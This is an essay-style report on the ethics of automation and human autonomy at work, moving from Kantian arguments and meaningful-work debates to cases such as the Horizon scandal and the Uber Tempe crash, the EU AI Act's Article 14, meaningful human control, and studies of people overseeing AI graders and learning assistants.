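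He adds a more demanding test, which is whether an agent can judge that a rule is valid for all agents of its kind, itself included, and then decide not to follow it just this once. In his view, people can do this, even if they usually behave predictably, but no robot could. Kant would probably have found this a strange proof of autonomy, since the man who makes the false promise is also making an exception for himself.

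Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same tradition. They reject the common definition of an autonomous machine as one that pursues its own agenda independently of its operator. They argue that a mosquito's bite and a person's hiccup have only physical causes, whereas holding one's breath to stop the hiccup is an action because the person's reasons also explain it. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and a reason that justifies an action for one agent must justify it for every agent in the same position. Someone who lies because it is convenient is therefore committed to everyone lying when it is convenient, but then nobody would believe the lie, so the reason is incoherent. Hooker and Kim regard ethical principles as the conditions for coherent reasons, so they conclude that unethical behaviour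 is never autonomous and that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. They do not claim that anyone can or should build one.

The weak point is the idea that incoherent reasons explain nothing. A swindler wants other people to be honest and himself to be an exception, which is unfair but explains his lie. The conclusion that people act autonomously only when they act well also makes it hard to see why anyone is to blame for acting badly. Henry Sidgwick, an English moral philosopher, raised this problem for Kant in 1888. Kant's later writings contain a possible answer, since they distinguish the will, which gives the moral law, from the power of choice, which can follow that law or not. Autonomy is then a capacity that people keep even when they misuse it, but a machine with the same capacity could misuse it too.

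Hooker and Kim also give a narrower account of when interference violates someone's autonomy. They treat a decision as a conditional plan. A person who steps into the road to catch a bus has decided to cross if no car is coming, so a robot that pulls the person out of the path of an unseen car does not go against that decision. A robot that stops a theft and prevents nothing else does not compromise anyone's autonomy either. But a robot that locks its owner in a closet to prevent tax fraud does violate the owner's autonomy, because it also prevents many innocent actions.

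A dispatcher presumably means to set a route only if it conflicts with no other, so by this reasoning an interlocking that blocks a conflicting route respects the dispatcher's decision. An employer who removed all the dispatcher's controls to prevent the same mistake would come closer to locking the closet. Stensson and Jansson's right to be wrong is broader, and they have not shown why it should extend to cases in which the machine only prevents what the operator was trying to avoid.

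Engineers and philosophers can keep using "autonomy" differently as long as they keep track of which sense they mean. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Responsibility* describes an autonomous system as one that achieves certain goals under uncertainty without human intervention, and a self-governing person as one who acts on their own reasons or values rather than under external coercion. It adds that scholars still disagree about whether autonomy requires rational self-governance and how the idea applies to people constrained by power relations. Most employees are constrained in this way to some degree.

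### From dignity to the control room

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from Kant's ethics to the design of work. It can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human beings have moral autonomy in Kant's sense.
2. Moral autonomy gives them dignity, so nobody may treat them merely as means.
3. Anyone who uses people to carry out a plan, and gives their own judgement no part in it, treats them merely as means.
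4. An employer who denies operators control over their work system uses them in this way.
5. Such an employer therefore wrongs the operators, even if the output is good.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The first two premises come from Kant. The third goes somewhat further than the *Groundwork*, where the test is whether the other person could agree to the treatment and share its purpose. A defender of the third premise can say that people cannot share a purpose that nobody lets them think about, but someone may understand and support a plan without having a say in how to carry it out.

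The fourth premise needs the most defence, because it moves from moral autonomy to control authority and job discretion. Stensson and Jansson try to close this gap by arguing that accepting externally defined values and behaviours "implies heteronomy". They compare leaving a planned route with rejecting a proposal, which they consider an essential part of free will. They add that operators who have no sense of the system's limits cannot discern their options or the consequences. This is reasonable, since people can hardly choose an option they cannot see. But accepting an outside rule is not heteronomous if the operator has good reasons of her own to accept it, as Gransche's reading of Kant allows.

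A second defence appeals to responsibility. According to Stensson's doctoral thesis, *The Quest for Edge Awareness, Lessons not yet learned*, the human role is to be involved and responsible, which requires awareness and controllability. It seems unfair to make operators answer for a process they can neither follow nor influence. But an employer could remove the unfairness by accepting the responsibility and leaving the machine in control. To object to that arrangement, a defender has to show that people lose something they are entitled to when they are no longer answerable for their work. Chiodo thinks they do, because she regards individual responsibility as the core of being human. Yet nobody thinks a railway wrongs its passengers by not making them answerable for driving the train.

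A defender could also follow Rosenbrock and start from particular jobs. The worker with the tweezers spends all day carrying out a plan that leaves her almost nothing to decide, and her employer plausibly uses her merely as a means. The fourth premise is much harder to believe of a dispatcher who plans the traffic all day but cannot override the interlocking. Both workers lack some control over their work system, so the defender needs to specify which kind of control matters and how much of it an employer has to leave people.

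## Whether respect for autonomy requires control at work

In *Meaningful Work* (1982), the philosopher Adina Schwartz asks whether an employer hires people to achieve a goal and lets them choose the means, or hires them to perform exactly specified actions. This test separates the worker with the tweezers from the dispatcher. Her first example is Adam Smith's pin factory, which divides the work into eighteen operations, so that one man draws out the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it. Assembly-line workers and clerks at automated checkouts have similar jobs. Other people decide the order of their tasks, the pace and even how they move their bodies, so they spend the day "blindly pursuing ends that others have chosen". Schwartz argues that anyone who wants a just society to respect all its members as autonomous agents must oppose such jobs and ask the government to help reorganise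 industrial work.

Her test is about job discretion, so the dispatcher can pass it despite the interlocking. But an operator who watches a reliable automated plant at night may fail it. She can shut the plant down at any moment, yet on most nights she has nothing to plan or decide. By this test, an employer can give operators full control authority and still fail to respect them.

### Dull work and the rest of life

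If autonomy means shaping one's life as a whole, a few dull hours a day at work seem compatible with it. A checkout clerk may run a choir or bring up children outside work, and may think of the job as a tolerable way to pay for that life.

Schwartz replied that people can't keep their working hours separate in this way, because those who do mechanical work for years become less able to make and adjust plans of their own, and less interested in doing so. Some evidence for this comes from the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who interviewed nearly 700 American men in 1964 and again in 1974. Men whose jobs required more thought and independent judgement became more flexible thinkers, even after allowing for how flexible they had been ten years before. The effect of the job was about a quarter as strong as the effect of earlier flexibility. Flexible thinkers also moved into more complex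 jobs, so the estimate depends on a statistical model to separate the two effects.

If Schwartz's argument needs this evidence, it rests partly on consequences, and a few months at a checkout would do little harm. But this consequence differs from the health effects of low control, because the job would gradually weaken the worker's capacity for autonomy, which is what the ethical claim is about.

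### Dignity in any job

The business ethicist Norman Bowie derives a longer list of requirements from Kant in *A Kantian theory of meaningful work* (1998). Workers must enter the job freely. The job must let them exercise autonomy and independence, develop their rational capacities and earn enough to live on. It must also support their moral development, and the employer must not interfere with their own ideas of how to be happy.

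Critics can reply that, for Kant, people have dignity because they are capable of governing themselves, and that they keep this capacity in any job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* describes a related tradition in which all work has dignity. The Black American educator Booker T. Washington, for example, saw as much dignity in tilling a field as in writing a poem. Telling workers that their jobs lack dignity may insult them.

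Yet Washington also condemned exploitation as an offence against dignity. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert has shown how both ideas can be true. He distinguishes status dignity, which people have because of their capacities, from condition dignity, which they have only when others treat them as those capacities require. An enslaved person keeps status dignity but lacks condition dignity. An employer can therefore wrong workers without making them less worthy of respect.

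This answers the objection but leaves open what treatment the capacities require from employers. *A Kantian theory of capitalism* (Bowie, 2015) holds that, at a minimum, nobody may treat labour as a commodity and, at a maximum, a firm ought to provide its employees with meaningful work.

The difference matters because Kant distinguished strict duties, such as not deceiving people, from wide duties, such as helping them, which leave some choice about whom to help and how much. If providing meaningful work is a wide duty, a railway that never considers it acts badly, but no particular dispatcher can claim that she is owed more discretion. The ethical claim that the railway wrongs her therefore depends on a strict duty. Bowie's minimum seems to be one, but a railway could plausibly meet it through honest dealing and a fair contract while leaving the dispatcher little discretion.

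### Choosing dull work

Many liberal philosophers think governments should stay neutral between ideas of a good life and so should not rank jobs by how meaningful they are. Beate Roessler describes this position in *Sinnvolle Arbeit und Autonomie* (2012) and argues against it in *Meaningful Work: Arguments from Autonomy* (2012). Most people have to work to live, so choosing a job is unlike choosing a hobby. Work also shapes the people who do it, so those who are never autonomous at work find it hard to be autonomous elsewhere.

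In 1987, Richard Arneson defended the liberal position. He imagined an efficient economy in which workers ran their own firms and shared the benefits and burdens fairly, and argued that the government should still not intervene to make work more meaningful, because people may reasonably want other things from work.

Suppose placing wires with tweezers pays £18 an hour and a job with more discretion pays £15. Over a 40-hour week the dull job pays £120 more, and a parent may reasonably prefer the money. If the government taxes her to subsidise interesting jobs, she pays for other people's preferences.

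People seem to differ in this way. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and working hours. Most would not accept lower pay to set their own schedule, but on average applicants would give up about 20 per cent of their pay to avoid an employer who could set their hours at a week's notice, largely because they disliked working evenings and weekends. The experiment concerned hours, and people may place more value on discretion over how they work.

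In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009), Arneson argued against his own earlier conclusion. He now thought a government might have to intervene to promote good lives, protect people from bad choices or be fair to the worst off. But none of these reasons is based on respect for autonomy, and protecting people from their own choices can conflict with it. His change of mind therefore supports the case for better jobs more than it supports the Kantian argument for them.

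He also assumed a fair economy in his original answer. In a real economy, someone may take the job with the tweezers because she has to pay rent and no other employer is hiring. Her agreement is then only weak evidence that she would have accepted the job if she had a decent alternative.

Yeoman (2014), in *Conceptualising Meaningful Work as a Fundamental Human Need*, rejects the idea that meaningful work is just a preference. People often trade away things they need, such as sleep, so trading away meaningful work does not prove that they don't need it. But many retired people live well without a job. People may need meaningful activity of some kind, and a dull job with short hours and good pay could leave time for it.

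A job can also give a worker autonomy without being meaningful. Althorpe argues in *What is Meaningful Work?* that meaningful work has to be complex and has to involve people in what it contributes to others. An operator might have complete discretion over a plant whose products go straight to landfill. Her employer would respect her judgement and still give her pointless work, so an argument for meaningful work is not necessarily an argument for control.

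Unlike the choice between two jobs, automation can change a job after someone has accepted it. Someone who takes the job with the tweezers knows what it involves. A dispatcher may have taken her job because she likes planning traffic, and managers may later introduce an automated planning program and order her to leave it on. She can resign, but few other employers will pay for twenty years' knowledge of one stretch of railway. Her agreement to the original job does not justify the change, and the managers owe her at least a reason and a chance to object. The Nordic grid operators who wanted more automation would not have this complaint if they got it.

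### Passengers and patients

Passengers and patients are also ends in themselves, and they usually have much more to lose than the operator. In 2004, more than a hundred intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, began a programme to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. Doctors had to follow a short checklist that included washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic and removing catheters no longer needed. Infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within eighteen months.

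The study had no control group. When English hospitals later introduced a similar programme in stages, infections were also falling in units that had not yet started, so the checklist may explain only part of the drop. Even so, a doctor who skipped hand-washing could hardly defend that by appealing to her autonomy.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, discuss a similar conflict over driverless cars. Some philosophers want owners to choose how their car should act if it can't avoid hitting someone, since this is a moral decision. But if most owners chose to protect themselves, cyclists and old people might systematically bear more of the risk without having a say. Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that a parliament or government should have the final authority, because it can represent everyone affected.

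The rights of third parties are a good reason to limit control authority, as the interlocking does, but a much weaker reason to take away job discretion in general. Dictating how a factory worker picks up a light bulb makes nobody safer. The Michigan programme gave people authority as well as taking it away, since nurses could stop a doctor who was not following the checklist, except in an emergency.

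The nurses' authority suggests how Kant's moral autonomy can bear on the design of work. An employee who judges that an instruction will endanger a patient should be able to say so, and normally to refuse, without being punished. The employee needs enough information to make that judgement and some protection from managers, but not an override button. A right to refuse is also different from a right to act alone, which would have let one doctor ignore the checklist.

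### Control over the right things

Software designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when programs called software agents began to act on their users' behalf, for example by sorting mail or arranging meetings. In *User Autonomy* (1996), the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), they proposed judging agents by how well they support users' autonomy, as well as by competence, efficiency and reliability, and considered when limits on that autonomy are justified.

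Friedman and Nissenbaum argue that autonomy requires control over the right things at the right level, not over every detail. Friedman's example was a workstation whose built-in microphone could be turned off only through software. Users who wanted a private conversation needed a physical switch, and control over how the computer encoded the sound would not have helped them.

Dispatchers using STEG have control at roughly the right level, because they decide the order of the trains and leave individual signals to the machine. The British dispatchers described earlier can block a single signal but can't edit the program's plan, so they have less control over what matters to them even though they control more of the details.

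The idea is harder to apply to work systems than to a mail program, though. A mail program serves its user, so her goals determine what she needs to control, but a route-setting program serves the railway and its passengers, whose goals may differ from the dispatcher's. Friedman and Nissenbaum's account therefore helps a designer give operators useful control, but it does not establish how much control an employer owes them.

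Some recent accounts divide autonomy into several parts. In *Automating Autonomy*, Boro, Lucchini and Lagos (2025) take three dimensions of autonomy from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie (2014) and apply them to surveillance cameras, smart meters and medical chatbots. The dimensions fit work as well.

| Dimension | What it involves | How an operator might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | having the freedom and opportunities to make one's own choices | An app dictates the route, the pace and the breaks |
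| Self-governance | choosing in line with one's own values and beliefs | Fear of blame for delays leads a dispatcher to act against her own judgement |
| Self-authorisation | regarding oneself as entitled to decide, with recognition from others | Managers dismiss her warnings because the software shows no fault |

Control authority mainly concerns self-determination, so an operator could have all the controls she wants and still lack autonomy because nobody takes her judgement seriously. Boro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a diabetic patient who knows from experience how certain foods affect her energy, while a chatbot accounts only for her blood glucose. The chatbot might be right about the glucose, but a doctor would still want to hear what the patient has noticed.

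Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, divide autonomy differently, into agency, freedom and responsibility. Agency is the ability to make intentional decisions, freedom is the absence of outside interference, and responsibility is the ability to give reasons for one's choices. Responsibility in this sense overlaps with self-authorisation, which includes accountability, but Mackenzie puts more weight on recognition by other people. Van de Poel and colleagues also accept that technology may take over control as long as it does not diminish autonomy. That is reasonable, but designers can't apply it until someone decides which part of autonomy matters most in their case. Until then, a critic can argue that almost any machine reduces autonomy, and its manufacturer can usually argue the opposite by choosing a different part.

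### Control of the car and control of one's life

Driving automation, for example, can produce both at once. Santoni de Sio and Fossa first consider control over driving, from pressing the pedals to deciding when to overtake. Decisions such as how much room to give a cyclist express values, so a car that makes them can bypass the driver's moral judgement. To protect this kind of autonomy, designers should prefer partial automation, which leaves some decisions to the driver.

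They then consider whether people can live as they want. A blind person gains nothing from sharing control with the machine, but a fully automated car could take her to work or to see friends. With full automation, a commuter wouldn't have to supervise the car, so he could read on the way and live farther from the office. Giving up control of the car can therefore give people more control over their lives. But people who enjoy driving would lose something they value if full automation replaced it.

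A similar trade at work is less likely to benefit the operator. A commuter who stops driving keeps the time she saves, but an employer usually decides how to use the time that automation saves its staff. British railway managers used it to give each dispatcher more railway to control. A lorry driver whose employer buys a driverless lorry may lose his job. Delegation makes operators freer only if they get shorter hours, better pay or more interesting tasks in return.

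Santoni de Sio and Fossa also count people's influence over transport policy as a kind of autonomy. They cite the social scientist David Collingridge, who complained that officials consulted citizens on the best route for a new road but not on whether they needed the road. Employers can make the same mistake by deciding what to automate and then asking operators only about the screen layout. An operator who had a say in what to automate has more reason to accept the new system's rules as her own, even if it leaves her fewer controls. But she may still be outvoted, and a past consultation does little for operators who join the firm later.

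### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for how organisations may blame the nearest operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

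Britain's Horizon case fits the idea even better. From 1999, people who ran local post offices had to keep their accounts on the Horizon computer system. When faults in the system produced false shortfalls, the Post Office demanded that the operators make up the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from Horizon. The operators could seldom see enough of the system's records to find the error, and the Post Office treated the software as more reliable than their word. In Mackenzie's terms, they lacked self-authorisation as well as control.

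Operators usually have some control, which makes it harder to decide what is fair. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking during automated driving and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a video shortly before the crash, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

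Vasquez could brake, and investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, and it had removed other safeguards. If only the operator is held responsible for such a failure, a company has less reason to improve the system.

Ordinary drivers get even less preparation. Banks, Shaw and Large (2018), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, argue that ethical debate has concentrated on how a driverless car should choose between victims, and has neglected the drivers who have to monitor a partly automated car. They discuss the Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2016 when his car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although Tesla told drivers to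 keep them there. The US road-safety regulator attributed the crash mainly to human error, according to Banks and colleagues. Accident investigators also criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention for so long.

Experiments reviewed by Banks and colleagues suggest that a driver needs about seven or eight seconds' notice to take over safely. Even then, steering can take 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise. Banks and colleagues cite Poulin and colleagues' warning that drivers could be held fully accountable while having no control, and conclude that drivers must stay in the loop at all times.

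The argument does not fully support the conclusion, because lawmakers can also prevent unfair blame by making someone else responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company behind an approved car is responsible for how it drives while it is driving itself, and the person in the driving seat generally is not. Keeping drivers involved may still be safer, but that is an instrumental reason for doing so.

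Respect for autonomy therefore supports a narrower claim than Stensson and Jansson's right to be wrong, one that does not entitle an operator to overrule a machine whenever she chooses. An employer wrongs workers by giving them nothing to plan or judge if this protects nobody and the workers have no decent alternative. It also wrongs them by blaming them for results they had no fair chance to influence, or by punishing them for reasonably refusing to endanger someone.

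On this view, the night-shift operator has little to complain about if she chose a well-paid job in a plant that automation makes safer for its neighbours. But she does have reason to complain if her employer expects her to rescue the plant after years without practice and plans to blame her for failing.

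## What this means for human oversight of automated systems

Employers who rely on people to step in when a machine fails increasingly face rules on human oversight, meaning arrangements under which people monitor an automated system and can correct or stop it. Most of these rules rest on the instrumental claim. Lawmakers want overseers to protect passengers, patients or benefit claimants from the machine's mistakes, and they say little about what employers owe the overseers. Older ergonomics standards address the overseer's own job more fully.

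### Standards for jobs and for screens

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards, including ISO 6385 on the design of work systems. In the current edition, ISO (2016) tells designers to balance human, social and technical requirements, and addresses managers and workers' representatives as well as ergonomists. It says people should do whole, recognisable pieces of work, use a variety of skills, get useful feedback, and have an appropriate degree of autonomy in deciding priorities, pace and procedure. This autonomy is also called job discretion. An employer can accept this guidance and still disagree with its staff about how much autonomy is appropriate.

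ISO 9241-110 covers interactive systems such as computer programs. Its controllability principle asks designers to let users keep control of the interaction, including its speed and sequence. Users should be able to interrupt a task, resume it later and, where the task permits, undo their last step. A form that logs people out halfway through and deletes their answers violates this principle.

ISO's controllability principle concerns the user interface more than the process the software controls. A British dispatcher can place reminders in any order and at any pace, but the program may set the route before she has finished. The software can therefore meet ISO's principle even when the dispatcher does not control the traffic in the Uppsala researchers' sense.

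Regulators can make such standards binding. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, note that Norway's oil and gas regulator requires companies to use ISO 11064, a standard for control centres. They also cite a 2015 report that found that when regulation required human-factors methods, companies became permanently more willing to consider human issues.

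### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

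- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

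For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this in policing, migration and border control.

The list in Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what Bainbridge thought an operator needs, including knowledge, current information and control authority, but it leaves out practised skill. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article requires employers to let overseers keep doing the task by hand.

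The words "as appropriate and proportionate" bring the fourth item closer to the weak form of the instrumental claim, since a provider can argue that an override would be inappropriate in an emergency brake. Without those words, the item would resemble the strong form. The second item is the least demanding, because people can know about automation bias and still fail to check. The last item depends on the system having a safe state to stop in.

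Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act hardly reflects the ethical case for user autonomy. A company could therefore comply even if its overseer spends her days bored, with almost nothing to decide, as long as she catches the errors.

No company has to comply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also includes access to essential services among these fields. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties will apply from 2 August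 2028.

### Meaningful human control

Article 14 is about people who oversee a system while it runs. Meaningful human control is a broader idea that came from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36 (the name is unrelated to the AI Act). Someone who launches an autonomous weapon without knowing what it will hit controls it only in a limited sense. Campaigners wanted people to have enough control to steer a system and answer for what it does.

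In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. They drew on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who would have stopped for a child meets the first part, and a sleepwalker does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines together:

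- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and changes when those reasons call for something else.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

The railway interlocking plausibly meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. It responds to a reason that dispatchers and passengers share, that trains must not collide, and signalling engineers understand it and are accountable for it. The Uber car in Tempe failed the tracking condition because it did not respond properly to a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It is doubtful that anyone met the tracing condition. The operator could brake, but she had been given a monitoring task that people do badly, and the people who designed that task were not in the car.

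The interlocking is under meaningful human control even though no dispatcher can override it, so this account supports only the weak form of the instrumental claim. The account also counts people far from the machine as controllers. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale for automated driving that runs from the driver's immediate reasons to the norms of society, and it includes designers and regulators among those who exert control. These people do shape what the car does, but a company could use the same reasoning to call a system well controlled while its operator has nothing useful to do.

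Critics mostly object that the idea is vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The tracking condition, for instance, does not specify whose reasons matter most. A benefits program may have to respond both to a claimant who needs the rent paid by Friday and to a ministry that wants to stop overpayments.

### Command instead of control

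Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of meaningful human control for military robots. They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, which limits what an army can do with more capable machines. They use Australian military doctrine, which ties command to responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

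Mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, is one model for human oversight of automated systems. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable level of risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. Cherns's principle of minimal critical specification gives factory workers a similar freedom.

The criticism fits some versions of meaningful human control better than others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version does not require anyone to steer the machine from moment to moment, so it is compatible with command. Mission command also depends on mutual trust and shared understanding between people who can explain themselves and answer for their choices. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A sergeant could ask what an order meant, but if a robot misunderstands the commander's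 intent, nobody further down the chain of command may notice.

Diplomats have moved away from the original term too. The United Nations group that discusses autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### A caseworker and four conditions

Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in 2024. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises them, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

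A welfare office uses a program that compares benefit claims with employers' payroll reports. A hospital cleaner receives three months' back pay in one month. The program treats the payment as a rise in income and proposes to stop her housing benefit on Friday. A caseworker reviews the proposal.

Causal power means that the caseworker can change what happens. She has it if she can put the suspension on hold, but not if she can only attach a comment that the payments department reads after the money has stopped, or if the program repeats its calculation overnight and restores the suspension she cancelled. The screen may show an "override" button in any of these cases.

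To use that power well, she needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the case, the program and the effects of her own actions. She can recognise the back pay if the screen shows the payslips and the income rule, but if it shows only a red flag and a risk score of 87, she cannot tell the cleaner from someone hiding a second job.

Self-control means that a reviewer is in charge of what she does and can keep her attention on it. Suppose checking the payslips takes ten minutes per review, but her manager expects 120 reviews in a seven-hour day. She has three and a half minutes for each, so she cannot make the check although she knows how. Late in a shift, tiredness can have the same effect even when the target is reasonable.

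Finally, she has fitting intentions if she wants to catch the program's errors. The office may discourage this by asking for a written justification only when she disagrees with the program, or by blaming her for any overpayment that follows. She may then approve a suspension that she could see was wrong and could have stopped.

All four conditions are necessary, so moderate weaknesses add up quickly. If each held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). In practice the conditions affect one another. A caseworker whose corrections disappear overnight will probably stop looking for errors and then learn less about how the program fails.

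Whichever condition is missing, the office's records still show that a person reviewed and approved the case. A low override rate may mean that the program is good or that the oversight is poor. To tell which, a manager could mix old cases with known errors into the caseworker's regular work and count how many errors the caseworker catches.

The Australian government made a mistake similar to the one in the imaginary cleaner's case. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, spread people's yearly income evenly over each fortnight of the year, although many had worked for only part of the year. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often wrongly. Officials had previously investigated income discrepancies themselves, and the scheme removed most of that work.

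### Overseeing an automatic grader

The four conditions cover what overseers need, but not whether anyone would want the job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with twelve people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology. The participants worked in four groups of three, and each group met twice for two hours.

In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their grades with the model's, which they soon found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. Participants were more positive when they concentrated on the model's likely weak points or on students who might fail because of an error. One participant who did this to protect students had a better experience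 than the rest of the group.

In the second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. All four added ways to sort or group the answers. Several wanted to see the machine's confidence level, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or unusual answers with colleagues.

Participants also chose to restrict their own freedom. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade because the buttons would tempt them to grade everything again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Faas and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires more than freedom of method, and that people also need to know where their role begins and ends. This conclusion counts against the idea that more control is always better. But a grading system that gives nobody a way to change a wrong grade would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, so a designer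 would have to remove the temptation to regrade everything while still letting people correct grades.

The researchers drew on the workshops and an existing theory of good work to derive twelve points for designers to consider. Two concern autonomy: letting overseers choose when to do the work, and letting them choose how to monitor and intervene. Nobody tested the designs, which existed only on paper, and the study did not measure whether any approach caught more errors. A twenty-minute session with no real grades at stake cannot show what the job is like after a month.

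### Three months with a learning assistant

Three of the same researchers, with new colleagues, then studied overseers over a longer period. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), they followed eight tutors on a statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised student conversations with the assistant every week and write down how it should have behaved.

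The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave out four questionnaires. After the first workshop they made six changes, which the tutors used from week nine.

| Change | What was new | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors could select conversations, for example by length | They valued the choice and could focus on the more stimulating ones |
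| Peer sharing | Tutors could show one another a conversation and comment on it | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their own reviews | They valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Tutors could set a conversation aside | One used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Tutors could write to a student, who could not reply | Some used it to deal with particular errors; it did little for contact with students |
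| Change in the assistant | The researchers rewrote its instructions once, using the tutors' reviews | Tutors wanted their reviews to keep having effects |

The tutors had few complaints about autonomy. They could decide how to review and what to aim for, although some wanted quicker options such as a thumbs-up. They complained mainly that the work was repetitive, that they could not tell whether it had any effect, and that it gave them little contact with students. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

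In the terms used for dispatchers, the tutors had plenty of job discretion but almost no control authority. They could write whatever they liked about the assistant, but their reviews changed its behaviour only once in three months. Workers can therefore score high for autonomy on a questionnaire while having very little influence over the machine.

The drawback of the tutors' discretion was that they contradicted one another, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that he had seen a problem in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because the teaching team or the provider has to choose a standard and take responsibility for it. The welfare caseworker would face the same difficulty if her office had not decided whether back pay counts as income for one month or three.

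After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for every tutor but one. All but one rated the task as equally or less relational than before, even though they had praised peer sharing. The researchers suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact the work gave them. The study had eight people, no comparison group and only about three weeks of use, so these ratings are weak evidence about any single change. The complaints about repetition and invisible effects are more convincing, because the tutors raised them in both workshops.

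### Too fast, too many or too complex

Some systems don't give an overseer enough time to act. Johnsen and Park observe that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to notice what is wrong, understand it and act correctly. Oversight can also be difficult when an assistant holds thousands of conversations in a term, or when a model weighs more factors than anyone can follow. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

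If speed is the problem, designers can sometimes slow the system down. American stock exchanges halt trading for fifteen minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day. The welfare office could likewise give two weeks' notice before it stops a payment. It would lose some money in overpayments, but the caseworker would have time to look into the case and the cleaner could send in her payslips. Emergency braking can't wait, so the machine should act first there, for the reasons Inagaki and Sheridan gave. Even where delay is possible, it achieves little if the caseworker still spends only three and a half minutes on the file.

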